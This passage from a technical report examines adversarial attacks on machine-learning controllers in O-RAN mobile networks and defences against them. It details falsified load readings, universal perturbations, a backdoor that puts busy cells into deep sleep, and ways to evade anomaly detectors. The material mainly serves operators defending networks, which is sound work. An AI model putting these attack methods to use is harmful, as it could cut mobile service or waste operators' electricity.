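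Timing also limits the attacker. In the trend example, the attacker needed changes of 4.8 points, but one of the changed readings had already arrived. An attacker who can alter only the newest reading has to lower it by 8 points instead. A universal perturbation for the rApp can assign a different change to each of a cell's 12 readings, ordered from newest to oldest. Each reading moves through all 12 positions as newer readings arrive, so the attacker has to rewrite the stored history before every decision. An application that supplies the data could do this, but a neighbour sending live reports could not.

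False loads may also contradict other measurements. The emulator records each cell's PRB utilisation, throughput and average number of connected phones. If reported utilisation falls from 66% to 16% while the other two stay the same, the figures are inconsistent. The power-saving rApp reads only utilisation, so the attacker can ignore this inconsistency unless other software compares the figures. When a model uses more varied inputs, the attacker has more relationships between them to preserve. *RAN-Aware Adversarial Training for Robust Near-RT RIC Handover Control* (Chakma and Choi, 2026) considers physically plausible attacks on models that choose cells using signal strength, channel quality and phone movement.

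A five-point change would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in load. A 50-point drop across a whole sector at 20:30 would be obvious to an engineer looking at the graph, but an automated controller may act on it before anyone looks. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that false values were easier to detect the further they were from normal, and they expect subtler changes to do less damage. Gajjar and colleagues leave the balance between stealth and impact to future work.

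Together, these constraints make it seem unlikely that small, unnoticed changes could suddenly shut down the whole network. A more realistic danger is an insider with write access who makes large changes in a few sectors at a chosen moment, such as during a major public event.

### Keeping cells awake

False inputs can also waste electricity by making a quiet sector look busy. At 23:00 in the residential example, the total load is 49%. Under the total-load rule, the attacker can keep capacity cell 2 awake by raising each of the three readings by about 10 points. By 03:00 both capacity cells are asleep, and the attacker would have to raise the coverage cell's reading from 15% to 80% to wake one. Keeping a cell awake is therefore much easier than waking it later.

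Sleeping saves 7.5 kWh per sector per day in the invented network. An attacker who prevented all sleeping would cost the operator €1.50 per sector per day, or about €2.2 million a year across 4,000 sectors. A single sector is hardly worth attacking, but a universal perturbation would make it practical to attack them all. Users would notice nothing, so the waste could continue for months unless the operator compared actual savings with expected savings.

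Gajjar and colleagues do not report a success rate for each target command, so their results do not show whether "activate both" is easier to produce than "deactivate both". An operator should test the two separately.

### Repeating the test on recorded data

An operator can adapt the published test to its own model without touching the live network:

1. Select recorded inputs from many days, and mark those from the busiest hours.
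2. For each party in the access table, list the readings it can change and whether it can change stored ones.
3. Compute perturbations for "deactivate both" and "activate both" at budgets of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 points, using the original model and several surrogates.
4. Apply random changes of the same size for comparison.
5. Run the resulting commands in an emulator, and measure unserved demand and extra electricity.

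The attack computed on the original model gives a good estimate of the worst case, and attacks computed on the surrogates show how much of that damage an outsider could cause. If random changes do almost as much damage as calculated ones, the model is unstable even without an attacker, and ordinary measurement errors may already be causing wrong commands.

The smallest input change that switches off a busy cell is more informative than an average success rate. If a change of about 30 points is needed at the evening peak, the model is roughly as hard to deceive as the total-load rule. If 5 points are enough, the model has probably learned a fragile pattern.

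### Interference detection and traffic steering

Some other network models fail under much smaller perturbations. In 2024, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues attacked two versions of an xApp that detects jamming (*System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*). The attacker had white-box access and could write to the shared database. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the version that reads spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the version that reads network measurements.

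They also tested the attack over real radio links. A phone sent data for 90 seconds without interference, then for 90 seconds with a jammer on. When the xApp failed to detect the jamming, the base station did not adapt its transmission settings, so throughput fell and more data arrived with errors. The attacker needed both false data and a jammer to cause this harm, whereas false data alone can switch off a cell.

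Chiejina and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram version was more vulnerable because its input is larger, with 16,384 pixels compared with 60 numbers in the other version. The linear formula supports this explanation, since many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. The power-saving model has far fewer inputs than a spectrogram, which may partly explain why attacks with small budgets had so little effect on it.

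Gajjar and colleagues attacked a similar spectrogram detector without access to the model. The next table gives the detector's accuracy when they used their DenseNet surrogate. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| ε | Separate FGSM change for each input | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% |
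| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% |

The separate changes did more damage at every budget, but these figures apply only if the attacker has time to compute the changes. On the live testbed, the universal perturbation harmed service more consistently. The detector results also confirm that a surrogate's agreement with its target is a weak guide to how well an attack will transfer. A ResNet surrogate agreed with the detector 98.8% of the time and a MobileNet surrogate only 82.8%, yet MobileNet's universal perturbation did more damage at every budget from 0.2 upwards.

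Traffic steering is closer to energy saving, because it determines which cell serves each phone. Aizikovich and colleagues simulated six cells and 50 moving phones. A model predicted the service quality each phone would get from nearby cells, and the controller moved phones accordingly. One cell falsified its own measurements to raise its predicted quality. The attacker trained a substitute for the prediction model and used it to find suitable false values.

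The rogue cell served 10.6 phones on average, compared with 4.3 in the simulation without a rogue cell. That is about two and a half times as many, or 148.5% more, though the paper reports it as 248.5% more. The worst-affected neighbouring cell dropped from 14.3 phones to 8.2, and to 7.2 when there were two rogue cells. Aizikovich and colleagues assume that operators sharing a network are paid for the phones they serve, which gives a rogue operator a reason to cheat.

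This is stronger evidence for the threat from neighbouring operators than the rApp experiment, because the attacker changed only its own reports. The attack could also affect energy saving indirectly, because a rogue cell that draws phones away from a neighbouring cell lowers that cell's true load. An energy-saving model might then switch off the neighbouring cell, even though nobody had altered the model's inputs.

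### Poisoned sleep control

The closest published experiment on a different energy-saving model tested poisoning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control*, simulated one large cell that always stays on and eight small cells that learn together when to be active, asleep or in deep sleep. Sleep cuts a small cell's power use by 50% and deep sleep by 65%. In the attacks described here, one of the eight small cells was malicious and falsified 5% of its training data, or 0.625% of the total.

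In one attack, the malicious cell altered the rewards the model learns from. This reduced the network's energy efficiency by 18% at the highest traffic level. Zhang and colleagues write that the false rewards favour staying active, but their formula has the opposite sign, so it isn't clear whether the attack was meant to keep cells awake or put them to sleep. The drop in efficiency doesn't settle this, because they define energy efficiency as throughput divided by power, which falls if cells waste electricity or if users get less data.

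The other attack planted a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a rare input. The model learned to put a small cell into deep sleep when its load was extremely high, and energy efficiency fell by 52%. An attacker can trigger the backdoor with just a phone that generates a huge amount of traffic. Phone users can't make a busy cell look quiet, but this attack doesn't require it because the backdoor responds to real high load.

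An operator could acquire a backdoored model without taking part in shared training. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) warns that the expense of training control models has created a growing market for pretrained models from third parties, and that any of these models might contain a backdoor. Tests on ordinary recorded traffic are unlikely to reveal it, because the attacker chooses a trigger that seldom occurs. The operator should therefore also test extreme cases, such as a sudden rise to 100% load in one cell, and check that the model never responds by switching that cell off.

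## Making the model and its inputs harder to deceive

An operator can check load readings before the energy-saving model uses them, train the model to tolerate errors, and limit what its commands can do. This section covers these defences in the order data reaches them.

### Checking where readings come from

Restricting who can write to the load data removes many opportunities for evasion. The operator can also have each base station sign its readings, so that the model's software can reject altered readings. However, an rApp that cleans load data for other rApps would invalidate the signatures even if it were not malicious. The energy-saving rApp can avoid this by reading the original counters and cleaning the data itself.

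A signature shows who sent a reading but not whether it is true, so a compromised base station can still sign a false reading. True readings can also mislead. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a device that deliberately causes a radio condition and then reports it truthfully, which authentication can't detect. An attacker could similarly mislead an energy-saving model by running large downloads to keep a cell awake.

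### Comparing readings with each other

Suppose an attacker reports the residential sector's 20:30 peak as a total load of 27% instead of 175%. The core network separately counts the data it sends to the base station, and its count would be about six times the normal amount for a 27% load. The site's electricity meter would also show more power use than nearly idle cells need.

A limit on sudden changes would also catch this attack, but an attacker could avoid the limit by lowering the readings a further five points every 15 minutes, reaching a 50-point error in two and a half hours. Comparing the readings with the core network's count would still reveal the error.

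The number of independent counters an operator needs depends on how many an attacker can falsify. If two counters measure the same load and one shows 30% and the other 90%, the operator can't tell which is false. A third counter that hasn't been falsified will agree with the accurate one. For accurate counters to outnumber q false ones, the operator needs at least 2q + 1 in total.

Al-Eryani proves a more general rule for measurements that are related but not identical. Without measurement noise, a safety monitor can withstand q false measurements exactly when removing any 2q measurements would still leave enough to tell whether the network is safe. In the example network, a monitor that had to work out the network's full state could tolerate one false measurement, while a monitor that needed only the total load could tolerate three. For a monitor that watched for outages in individual cells,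 adding three counters that attackers couldn't influence raised the number of tolerable false measurements from two to six. An energy-saving system could use the base station's own load counters for this purpose, if it reads them before any other application handles them.

### A detector for rogue cells

Aizikovich and colleagues automated such comparisons in MARRS, which they designed to catch the rogue cell that falsified its measurements to attract phones. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. If an autoencoder has trained only on honest reports, it usually rebuilds honest reports well and unfamiliar ones badly. MARRS works in four steps:

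1. An autoencoder for each cell compresses a short series of 11 measurements, including throughput, resource-block use, signal strength and the number of phones arriving and leaving.
2. The software combines this summary with the average of the other cells' summaries.
3. A second autoencoder tries to rebuild the cell's original measurements from the combined summary.
4. If the error exceeds a threshold, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

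They trained it on 10,531 records from a simulated network of six cells and 50 phones, and compared it with other ways of spotting unusual data. In the next table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of false reports that the detector caught.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 83.7% | 52.2% | 100% |
| One-class SVM | 87.1% | 57.8% | 98.5% |
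| Plain autoencoder | 87.3% | 79.3% | 100% |
| MARRS | 99.2% | 95.8% | 100% |

MARRS's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.978. Using only the first autoencoder, without the other cells' data, lowered accuracy to 91.7%.

MARRS would be less precise in a live network, where nearly all reports are genuine. Its scores imply that about 18% of the test reports were false and that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the genuine ones. The hypothetical operator's active cells send about 750,000 reports a day, so the same error rate would cause about 7,500 false alarms. Aizikovich and colleagues also tried judging several consecutive reports together, for example by majority vote. This removed all false alarms from their test, but it would help less during a storm or a football final, when many genuine reports in a row look unusual.

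The attacker chose the rogue cell's values to fool the traffic-steering model and didn't try to fool MARRS. Subtler changes may also be harder to catch. According to Al-Eryani, the detector that Alimohammadi and colleagues built for forged measurements caught 62% to 99% of them, depending on how much the attacker exaggerated the values.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* teaches a model to give the right command even when someone has altered its inputs. The developer uses an attacker's methods to compute harmful changes to some training inputs. The developer still labels each altered input with the command that suits the true loads, then trains the model on the altered and original inputs together.

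Gajjar and colleagues tried this on the xApp that detects interference in spectrograms. They altered 1,500 training examples at each of seven budgets between 0.02 and 0.5, then added the 10,500 altered examples to the originals. To fool the retrained model, an attacker had to increase the average distance between true and altered inputs by 0.16. The attack still succeeded, and no version of the xApp withstood an average distance of more than 0.35.

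Adversarial training also made the power-saving rApp harder to deceive, though again it did not stop the attack. Gajjar and colleagues show the effect in a graph without giving percentages. The defence probably looks stronger in their test than it would in practice, because they computed the altered training examples on a DenseNet surrogate, the same type the attacker used, and an operator wouldn't know which surrogate an attacker had chosen. Kirana and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attacks it trained on and become less robust to new ones.

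Large budgets cause a further problem for energy saving. An attacker who can lower every reading, including the stored ones, by up to 52 points can make the residential example's 20:30 peak look exactly like 23:00. Because no model can distinguish identical inputs, training on the altered input would teach the model to keep both capacity cells awake at 23:00 too, which wastes electricity.

It makes more sense to train on changes that a real attacker could make. Chakma and Choi use physically plausible attacks to train a model that controls handovers. For an energy-saving model, the developer could choose the changes from the access table, for example by altering only the neighbouring cells' loads or only the newest readings.

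### Defensive distillation

*Defensive distillation* trains a second model on the first one's probabilities. Most classifiers turn their raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If three commands have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, but 40%, 33% and 27% at T = 10. The softer figures show the second model which commands were close alternatives. The developer proceeds as follows:

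1. Train a *teacher* model at a high temperature.
2. Record its softened probabilities for the training inputs.
3. Train a *student* model of the same size to match these probabilities and, to a lesser extent, the correct answers.
4. Use the student at a temperature of 1.

The student's output should change more smoothly as its inputs change, which gives an attacker a smaller gradient to follow. Chiejina and colleagues tested this method on their interference detectors. Attacks at ε = 0.1 had cut accuracy to below 4%, and distillation restored it to 96% for the detector that uses spectrograms and 98.3% for the one that uses network measurements.

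Gajjar and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on a similar spectrogram detector. An attacker needed to increase the average distance by only 0.05 to overcome distillation, less than a third of the increase needed against adversarial training. On the power-saving rApp, distillation reduced targeted attacks more than adversarial training did at small budgets, but its effect varied at larger ones.

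The next table compares the tests on the spectrogram detectors.

| | Chiejina and colleagues | Gajjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full knowledge of the model | Only its inputs and answers |
| Source of the gradients | The detector's own model | A surrogate |
| Budgets used in adversarial training | 0.02 only | Seven, from 0.02 to 0.5 |
| More effective defence | Distillation | Adversarial training |

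Distillation worked better against the attacker who knew more because it mainly hides the model's gradients, which an attacker with a surrogate doesn't need. Gajjar and colleagues believe their surrogate copied the distilled model's decisions so closely that the hidden gradients no longer mattered.

Chiejina and colleagues also tested a narrower range of attacks, with budgets of no more than 0.1 and only two methods, FGSM and five-step PGD. They do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for the distilled model. If they reused input changes designed for the original model, the test was even easier to pass. Their adversarial training used a single small budget, which may explain why it compared so poorly with distillation. Their result shows that distillation can stop some simple, small attacks, but an operator shouldn't rely on it against an rApp that can train a surrogate.

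### Certified robustness

*Certified robustness* provides a proof that no attack within stated limits would work. A failed attack doesn't prove this. Atli's workshop slides give the example of a model that decides when a phone should change cells. A certificate would guarantee that the model's decision stays the same as long as the signal measurements change by no more than a stated amount.

For the energy-saving model, the guarantee might be that an error of up to five percentage points in each PRB utilisation reading never changes the command:

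f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.05.

No useful model can satisfy this for all loads, because its command has to change at some load. The rule from the previous section, which puts capacity cell 2 to sleep when the total load is below 80%, gives the wrong command at a true total of 82% if each of the three readings is just over two-thirds of a point too low. A more practical guarantee would cover only dangerous mistakes, for example that errors of up to five points per reading never produce a "sleep" command when the true total is at least 120%. The total-load rule meets this guarantee, because three such errors can lower the measured total to no less than 105%.

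For a neural network, a verifier can calculate the range of possible values at each step. Suppose a very small network gives a cell the score

2 × ReLU(latest load − 40) − ReLU(previous load − 50),

and keeps it awake if the score is above zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The true loads are 60% now and 58% before, so the score is 2 × 20 − 8 = 32. The verifier looks for the lowest possible score by assuming the lowest latest load and the highest previous load.

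| Largest error per reading | Lowest first ReLU value | Highest second ReLU value | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| 10 points | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| 12 points | 8 | 20 | −4 |

The score stays positive for any errors of up to 10 points, so the verifier can certify the decision without trying every combination. It can't certify the decision if errors can reach 12 points.

In larger neural networks, many units depend on the same reading. A simple verifier may treat the reading as high for one unit and low for another, which is impossible, and therefore fail to certify a safe decision. Complete methods avoid this, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation they require can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The power-saving model is a good candidate for these methods because it is small and has far fewer inputs than an image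 classifier.

Researchers have already applied verification to some telecoms models. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) cites work by Le and Matsumura that verified a neural network for predicting mobile-traffic load, probably the closest case to PRB utilisation. In *A Technical Framework For Formally Verifying AI Models Supporting 6G Network Functions*, Mahmud, Baby and colleagues (2025) apply verification to a model that manages radio resources. Developers can also use a verifier during training. *Canopy* (2024) does this for models that control internet congestion, using feedback on how far each model is from provably meeting a requirement.

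Operators should check that the verification tool suits the model. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports that one widely used tool had to be modified before it could handle a model that outputs numbers, as a load forecaster does. The tool can also be faulty. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray show that earlier certification programs could wrongly certify an output and that an attacker could exploit this. They wrote a replacement and proved that its code was correct.

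### Fixed limits on commands

A certificate offers no protection if the false readings exceed its limits. The operator can therefore add simple rules that block dangerous commands, whatever the model recommends. The base station or management platform should enforce them, because an intruder who took over the rApp could switch off any rules inside it.

The most basic rule is never to switch off a coverage cell. The example rApp has no command to do this, but other software that uses the same management interface might have one.

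A second rule could limit how many capacity cells sleep at once. Suppose capacity cell 1 in every sector must stay awake from 07:00 to 01:00. At 20:30, a false "deactivate both" command would then switch off only capacity cell 2. If all of cell 2's users moved to the coverage cell, demand there would be 48 + 61 = 109 blocks, but the cell has only 100. About 5% of the sector's demand would go unserved, compared with 43% without the rule. False load readings can't affect the rule, because it depends only on the clock.

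The electricity cost depends on the hours that the rule covers:

| When capacity cell 1 must stay awake | Extra electricity per sector | Cost per year, 4,000 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00–01:00, on the usual day | None | None |
| 07:00–01:00, if it would otherwise sleep until 09:00 on Sundays | 0.6 kWh each Sunday | €25,000 |
| All day, every day | 1.8 kWh a day | €526,000 |

On a typical day, the model keeps the cell awake during those hours anyway, so the rule doesn't reduce the energy savings. Extending it to the whole day would reduce the savings by 24% and prevent very little harm, because few people use the network between 01:00 and 07:00. New Year's Eve is an exception, and the operator could add such nights to the schedule.

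A network-wide limit would help against a universal perturbation that affects thousands of sectors together. The management platform could put cells to sleep in at most 10% of sectors in any 15-minute cycle. Applied at all hours, this limit would delay each capacity cell's sleep by an average of about 68 minutes and reduce the savings by 9%. If it applied only between 07:00 and 23:00, it would not reduce the savings on a usual day, because no cells normally go to sleep during those hours.

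The operator can also wake cells when load rises. Suppose the base station wakes both capacity cells if the coverage cell has been above 90% load for two minutes, and for the next hour ignores commands to put them to sleep. A successful attack could then overload the sector for only a little over two minutes in each hour, plus the time the cells take to start. Without the one-hour lock, the deceived model could put them back to sleep in its next cycle.

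This resembles *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor switches control from an AI model to a simple, verified fallback when the system approaches an unsafe state. Al-Eryani shows that the safety guarantee can fail if the monitor relies on measurements that an attacker can alter. The wake-up rule should therefore use the base station's internal load counter, not the copy that rApps can edit.

An attacker can still trigger the fallback by creating real traffic. The energy-saving model's fallback keeps every cell awake, so at worst the operator loses the savings of €1.50 per sector per day.

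### The electricity that defences use

A defence for an energy-saving model should not use more electricity than the model saves. Losada and colleagues measured the electricity used by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning. It divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so a false record can corrupt only one model. It then combines the models' outputs by vote.

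They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, and falsified between 5% and 40% of the training data. With 15 parts, accuracy stayed at around 80%. The attacker's intended errors stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was false, but rose to 28% when 40% was false. Dividing the data into 500 parts instead of 15 used over 200 Wh more energy, an increase of more than 10%, and lowered accuracy to about 50% because each model had so little data to learn from.

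The comparison covers only two versions of the defence, so it does not show how many more resources either needs than an undefended model. The defence also doesn't protect against evasion, because false readings arrive after training and reach all the models at once. Defences against evasion can need extra training too, and the electricity it uses should be counted. Adversarial training on the interference xApp increased the number of training examples from 1,500 to 12,000, so each pass through the data would take about eight times as much computation. MARRS needs two autoencoders per cell, or 24,000 for the invented operator.

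Even so, training is likely to be a minor expense. If the operator trained a separate model for each of its 4,000 sectors and each model needed an extra 200 Wh, retraining them all would cost about €160. A sector saves 200 Wh in less than 40 minutes.

False alarms could cost far more. If each one made the operator keep a sector's cells awake for 15 minutes as a precaution, it would waste an average of 78 Wh on the invented day. At 7,500 false alarms a day, that would cost about €43,000 a year. The operator should account for this cost when choosing the detector's threshold.

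Time is a constraint as well as electricity. Losada and colleagues point out that many defences are too slow for parts of the network that have to respond quickly. An energy-saving rApp that decides every 15 minutes has time to query several models, but an xApp on the fast controller may not.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can appear strong because the test attack was not designed to get past it. ETSI cites research in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, including its thresholds, and adapt the test attack to bypass it.

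| Defence | How to adapt the attack |
|---|---|
| Input checks | Look for changes that deceive the model without raising an alarm, including slow ones |
| Adversarial training | Use surrogates and methods that played no part in the training |
| Distillation | Train a new surrogate on the distilled model's commands |
| Certificate | Look for a wrong command within the certified limits, which would reveal a faulty verifier |
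| Fixed limits | Do as much harm as the rules allow, or trigger them to waste electricity |

To test a detector, let A be its anomaly score and τ the threshold for an alarm. As before, J measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen command. The tester looks for the change δ that will

minimise J(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and A(x + δ) ≤ τ.

The tester should then compare the results with those from the same search without the second condition. The detector is useful if changes of 30 points deceive the model when nobody checks the inputs, but no change that stays below the alarm threshold does. It adds very little if a slightly different 30-point change still deceives the model without raising the alarm.

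Some results suggest that a defence has only hidden the model's gradients. An attack computed on a surrogate model should not normally work better than one computed on the defended model. If it does, the direct attack was probably too weak, and the tester should try methods that do not rely on gradients. The attack success rate should also approach 100% when the attacker can set every reading freely, unless the model has stopped saving energy altogether.

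The tester should measure each defence separately and then run the attack in the emulator with all of them switched on. An attack that gets past the detector may still do little harm if the base station wakes the cells two minutes later. The tester should also run the defended system on several weeks of data that contains no attacks, including busy evenings and holidays, to measure how many false alarms it raises and how much of the energy saving remains.
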